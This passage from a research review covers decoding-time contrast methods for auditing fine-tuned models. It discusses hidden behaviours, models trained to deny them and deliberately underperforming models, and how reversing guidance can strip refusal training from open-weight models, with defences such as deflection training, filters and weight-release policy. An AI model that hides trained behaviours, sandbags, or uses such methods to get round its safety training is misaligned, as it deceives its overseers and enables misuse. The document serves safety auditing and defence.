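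CDD also recovered a detail that nobody had planted on purpose. The language model that wrote the training documents kept using the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, and the name appeared in CDD's output on all five subjects. On four of them, it appeared between 0.3 and 1.0 times as often in the output as in the documents. On the fifth, cake baking, it appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the output. The paper suggests that a change in how the documents were written may be responsible, but does not settle the question. Whatever the cause, the frequency of a detail in amplified text is a poor guide to its frequency in the training data.

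*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the logits of a model and its fine-tuned version without generating any text. The method runs both over the same ordinary web pages and counts which tokens' logits fine-tuning raises most often. A model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes gives higher logits to words such as "Cake" and "culinary" even where the text is about something else.

Diff Mining can find a token that fine-tuning has made more likely without the model having to generate it. Amplification can miss such a token. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, amplification at α = 1 raises it only to about 0.1%. At α = 2 it would be around 50%, but by then the text may have become incoherent. On a model trained to have 52 hidden biases, one pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of them. An auditor still has to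 work out which behaviour the words relate to.

These results may overstate how well the methods work on models in actual use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* found that training on one narrow subject leaves traces that simple comparisons can detect. Mixing in ordinary text makes the traces fainter. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining still worked better than the Activation Difference Lens when there was twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text.

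### Models that hide their behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

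An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Steering the model's activations towards honesty instead lowered it to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the investigator's guesses, because the investigator overlooked or misread the evidence.

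*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies adversarial decoding to the same 56 models. This method amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference to bring out tokens that are normally too unlikely to be sampled. When the reference is the original model, the contrast is between two models. The paper reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest component of fine-tuning's change to each part of the network.

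*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports that SVD rank truncation succeeds 85% to 98% of the time on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time on models trained on conversations, where ordinary questioning does about as well. If adversarial decoding matches these results, it also does much worse on models trained on conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% above, because this paper used GPT-5 as the investigator.

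Training on documents probably makes auditing easier because the documents describe the behaviour. Before the training against confessions, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on conversations. Removing that later training can bring back a description the model has learned, but it helps less if the model has only practised the behaviour.

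When the original model isn't available, adversarial decoding can use the fine-tuned model itself, given a safety prompt, as the reference. The paper reports that the method still works, which suggests that the safety prompt partly suppresses the hidden behaviour. As with other contrasts between prompts, the method should work less well for behaviours that the safety prompt hardly changes, which may include self-promotion.

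### Two conditions, one model

*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) contrasts a model's predictions after two opposing chains of reasoning. For example, if one chain argues for caution and the other for compliance, the contrast would push the answer towards one or the other. The paper applies this separately to a base model and to a version adapted to a particular field.

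Its main finding is that the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience by default, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a certain persona. This happened "even without amplification", so the finding is evidence that the persona prompt works as an attack, but not that contrasting chains of reasoning finds failures that ordinary prompting would miss.

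Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, also run one model under two conditions, but they add the predictions instead of subtracting one from the other:

log p(ordinary prompt) + w × log p(prompt asking for the behaviour)

At w = 1, this is the guidance formula with α = −0.5 and a temperature of 0.5. It favours words that fit the unwanted behaviour but the model might also have used without being asked. The software also discards any token whose ordinary probability is below a fixed minimum. A second language model plays the user, and in the full method it changes its approach after seeing which earlier conversations came closest to the behaviour.

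The experiments tested four models with 3 to 5 billion parameters on eight behaviours, and a language model rated how strongly each conversation showed the behaviour. When Qwen3.5-4B was tested for encouraging self-harm, the best of eight ordinary attempts averaged 51% of the maximum rating. Adding the second prediction raised this to 99.5%, and the full method reached 100%. The full method beat ordinary sampling in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Gemma-4-E4B stayed below 50% for encouraging self-harm, perhaps because it sometimes refused even when the prompt asked for the behaviour.

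High ratings are again a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs. In a simpler test with a single reply, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples they needed for the best one to match the average rating of one steered sample. The number ranged from 11 to 898. For Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the ratings for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, but matching them took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

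### False alarms

Amplified text comes from a model that nobody has trained or deployed. It may show the effect of a larger change when the actual change is too small to matter. In the experiment with OLMo, the amplified early version complied with the harmful request four times as often as the finished model did. Amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but exaggerated its size. Strong amplification can also produce text that the real model would almost never write, like the scrap of code in the six-year-old's answer.

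The judge can also introduce errors. Among the harmful answers about the husband that Aranguri and McGrath picked at random, one told the user to get a gun, but another suggested trying to befriend him before leaving. If a judge counts odd or clumsy advice as harmful, amplification may raise the number of answers counted as harmful just by making the text odder. In Skapars and Manino's comparison, the best of 898 samples may have been rated so highly partly because the judge was unusually generous.

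Current benchmarks provide little evidence of how often this happens. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator succeeds if one of ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. The CDD tests also used only models that had been given something to find. Kocher and colleagues mention a more realistic exercise in which auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately underperformed from three normal ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

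Amplifying a harmless fine-tune of similar size would show how many alarms the method itself produces. The most direct way to check a particular suspicious answer is to sample the ordinary model on the same prompt. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 30,000 independent attempts, its rate on that prompt is below 1 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence.

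## Who can use these methods, and what open weights mean for safety training

Nearly all the experiments so far used models that researchers could run on their own computers. Guidance requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary, under two conditions, at every step, and the software must be able to choose the next token from the combined scores. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, and so do the companies that develop closed models. Customers who send prompts to a closed model usually do not.

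Si and colleagues therefore classify contrastive decoding as a technique for open-weight models, whereas prompting works with any model that accepts text. Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models for the same reason.

### What the commercial services return

Some commercial services can return log-probabilities with the text. These would work as well as logits, but the services return too few of them. OpenAI's API returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*.

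A list of the 20 most likely tokens is often long enough for the target prediction. With a plausibility filter at β = 0.1, at most 20 tokens can pass if the most likely one has a probability of at least 35%. The reference prediction is more of a problem, because a token with a large contrast may rank far down its list. In the coherence-boosting example, "Natasha" had a probability of 1.7% with the full dialogue and 0.0042% with only the last few words, a contrast of 6.0. It ranked 3,358th in the second prediction, so a list of 20 would leave it out. If the twentieth token in that list had a probability of 0.3%, a developer would know only that the contrast for "Natasha" was at least 1.7.

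Developers also need to control which token comes next. OpenAI has a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, but it adds the same numbers throughout a response, while a contrast changes with every token. The setting is better suited to a constant adjustment, which did better than contrasts on the POPE questions about pictures. To apply guidance, a developer would have to request one token at a time under each of the two conditions, so an answer of 500 tokens would take 1,000 requests. The service might also treat the unfinished answer in each request as a complete message.

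Several of the strongest models don't allow even this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such option.

Google used to offer log-probabilities more freely, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers later complained on Google's forum that they could no longer get them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer reports that log-probability requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked until the service suddenly began rejecting them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities, but it gave no reason. Google's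 *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* ("content generation parameters") lists no option for them either, although the introduction to one group of settings still mentions token details.

Anthropic has an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* ("OpenAI SDK compatibility"), the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. With Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects temperatures below 1, so developers can't request greedy decoding.

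| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 models | Not available | Adjustable |
| Claude 4.7 and later (OpenAI-compatible interface) | Request ignored | Fixed at 1 |

None of these services gives customers enough access for guidance. A customer who wants a system prompt to have more effect has to write a better one. In Bi and colleagues' tests, better prompts achieved nearly all of the gain on the two Llama models. The companies could offer guidance strength as a setting, since they have all the logits, but they would have to pay for the second pass.

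### Programs for running open-weight models

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues announced that guidance was coming to several programs for running open-weight models, including llama.cpp, Hugging Face's Transformers library, exllama, oobabooga's web interface and SillyTavern. Developers sometimes drop such features when they rewrite a program, so current versions may no longer have the option.

In the Transformers library, guidance took one extra setting, and a negative prompt took another. Sanchez and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the sentence "Today, a dragon flew over Paris, France," with a guidance strength of 0.5. In all three sample texts, the dragon attacked or killed people. They then used "killing," as a negative prompt, and nobody died in the next three samples. These six samples from an old model only illustrate how little work guidance can take.

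If a program lacks the option, a user who controls the software can still run the model twice and subtract the logits in a few lines of code. But many companies run open-weight models on servers that return only selected results. According to an answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server can return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens but does not normally return full logits. Someone who rents access to an open-weight model on such a server may therefore be no better off than a customer of a closed one.

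### Strengthening and weakening trained behaviour

The guidance formula applies equally to good and bad behaviour. Changing the sign of α reverses the push, so a contrast that strengthens a trained behaviour can also weaken it. For example, ROSE and Self-CD used contrasts with a safety prompt for opposite purposes. Pushing in opposite directions can still have unequal effects, as He and colleagues found with user profiles.

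Published work has undone refusal training in open-weight models at decoding time.

However, making a model less reluctant to answer doesn't give it new knowledge, just as guidance didn't raise the smaller Pythia model's score on TriviaQA.

How much harm someone can do by weakening refusals therefore depends on what the model already knows. The harm is probably small with the small models used in most of these experiments, but if a model could give expert help with a weapon, its refusals might be the main obstacle to misuse.

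### Do output filters solve the problem?

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to get harmful answers or bypass safety training. They give two reasons why the risk is limited. First, the user has to describe the desired behaviour in the system prompt, so the method amplifies existing signals instead of discovering new kinds of attack.

This describes the method accurately but offers little reassurance, because someone who wants a harmful answer can easily write down what they want. Amplification can also make a behaviour usual when the prompt alone barely produces it, as it did with the weak-student persona. In their discussion, the researchers describe such results as showing an ability to "override core training objectives at inference time", which is much more than the word "amplify" suggests.

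Their second reason is that guidance is compatible with filters that check prompts and answers, and they recommend combining it with these filters and access controls in products for the public. This is a good argument when a service runs the model on its own computers, because a filter checks the text and can catch a harmful answer however the software chose the tokens.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, for example, describes classifiers that check for misuse in biology and computer security while the model is writing, and sometimes pause the answer for several seconds. They can also interrupt legitimate work, especially where defence and attack look alike at first. Developers can add their own check that scores or blocks prompts and answers.

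A filter is separate from the model, so anyone who runs downloaded weights can decide whether to use one. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can use a filter to guard against misuse by its customers, but the filter doesn't prevent misuse by the company itself or by someone running the same model at home. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) also point out that output filters can defend a model against tampering with its logits only if the model is closed.

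Access controls have the same limitation. A service can suspend an account, and OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each end user to help OpenAI detect misuse. But whoever releases a model's weights can't see who is using them or take them back.

### How much guidance adds to fine-tuning

People who can use guidance on a model can usually fine-tune it too. Fine-tuning requires examples and a training run, but afterwards the model needs no second pass or special software, and whoever fine-tuned it can share it with others.

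Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. Rachidy and colleagues changed how a model with 3 billion parameters responds to harmful requests in about 3 hours and 17 minutes on a single graphics processor. They wanted to make the model safer, but someone who wanted to make it less safe might not need much more compute. Many users wouldn't have to train anything, because uncensored models already exist and base models have no refusal training to undo. Zhao and colleagues ran some of their experiments on uncensored versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

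Guidance therefore probably adds little to the risk from small open-weight models. It may add more with very large ones, which need far more memory for training than for generating text. Guidance is also quicker to experiment with, since a user can change a prompt and see the effect within seconds. And it leaves no modified model that could be removed from a website. It is unclear how much these advantages would help someone with harmful intentions.

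Discouraging research on guidance would do little good as long as the same users can fine-tune the model, so the decision about whether to release the weights matters more.

### Making safety training harder to undo

Developers can also try to train models to stay safe even when someone interferes with decoding. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse, which leaves it with no other safe response if someone suppresses the refusal. Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to deflect by answering a harmless question on the same topic. For example, if a user asked for ideas for stealing from a museum, the model would explain how museums protect their collections.

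They took 100 harmful requests, had GPT-4o rewrite each as a harmless question, and built 3,400 training examples from them. Each example paired a harmful request with a safe reply to prefer and a harmful reply to avoid. They then fine-tuned three chat models with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO.

The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the models gave harmful answers to when an attacker interfered with decoding. A language model judged the answers. The deeper safety training comes from earlier work and teaches a model to return to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer. The researchers tested this training only on Llama 2.

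| Model | Original | Deeper safety training | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6 | 59.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3 | – | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | – | 13.1 |

Deeper safety training still relies on refusal. Rachidy and colleagues argue that someone who controls decoding can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one.

The training method also mattered. Trained on the same examples, Llama 3.2 gave harmful answers to 72.6% of the requests after DPO and 8.5% after CPO. One possible reason is that DPO only trains the model to make the safe reply more likely relative to the harmful one, which can happen even if both become less likely. CPO also directly rewards the model for giving the safe reply a high probability.

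Deflection training seems to have done little damage to general ability. On four tests with 100 questions each, most scores changed by no more than 2 points. When nobody interfered with decoding, the share of harmful answers fell from 36.2% to 0.4% for Mistral and from 6.2% to zero for Llama 3.2, but rose from zero to 1.5% for Llama 2.

Mistral's original answers also suggest that searching for stock refusal phrases can overstate safety. Such a search found refusals in 93.3% of them, but the judge rated 36.2% harmful. If both figures cover the same requests, at least 29% of the answers contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. Si and colleagues used a similar search when they re-tested ROSE, so their refusal rates may also overstate how safe the answers were.

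These results show that safety training can become more robust, but Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests after deflection training. The experiments covered only one kind of interference, and the researchers had designed the training examples to counter it. An attacker who knew about the defence could try another kind. Deflection is also a learned behaviour, like refusal, so further fine-tuning could probably remove it.

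Deflection can also mislead honest users. If a model mistakes a harmless question for a harmful one, it may answer a different question without saying so. With an open refusal, the user at least knows to rephrase. The main tests didn't include harmless questions that look harmful, such as those in XSTest, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since no change in decoding can recover facts the model never learned. Training a model not to reveal what it has learned is a weaker protection. In the auditing experiments, investigators could often identify hidden behaviours even though the models had been trained not to disclose them.

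Removing material from the training data has limits. Much of what could help an attacker also helps doctors, chemists and security engineers, so a model without it would be less useful to them. A capable model may be able to work out some of what is missing. Users can also restore the material by fine-tuning or supply it in the prompt, and the experiments with documents show that models often follow a supplied text even when it contradicts what they have learned. Data removal therefore helps most when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere.

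### Whether to release the weights

Outsiders would know much less about these methods without open weights. Si and colleagues needed full control of Llama 3.1 70B to discover that ROSE lowered its measured refusal rate. OpenAI's customers don't have enough access to GPT-6 Astra to repeat the test. An independent auditor would need even more access from the company to use logit diff amplification on a closed model, because the method requires versions from before and after training.

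Open weights also let people keep private documents on their own computers and adapt a model to purposes its developer didn't plan for, such as playing a pupil who struggles with arithmetic. Access to decoding can also help with safety. Si and colleagues point out that developers can quickly add or withdraw methods that need no training, for example when a new jailbreak appears, and keep a record of each change.

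The main argument for caution is that releasing a model's weights is permanent. If someone finds a serious fault in a closed model, its developer can fix it for everyone or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, people can keep using the old version. Refusal training still prevents accidental harm and discourages casual misuse of open-weight models, but a determined user can get around it. The potential harm from such users will grow as these models become more capable.

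Before releasing a model, a developer should therefore test what it can do without its refusals, including after fine-tuning. The developer should compare the results with what people can already do using existing open-weight models and public information. If the new model adds little, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk. If it would substantially help someone plan a biological attack, refusal training is too weak a safeguard to justify releasing it.

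A company that keeps its weights private could still give approved auditors full access to the logits and let customers adjust the guidance strength while its filters stay in place. This would allow much of the auditing and some of the customisation. However, researchers would need the company's permission to look for faults in its product, and the company might be least willing to give permission when the results could embarrass it.
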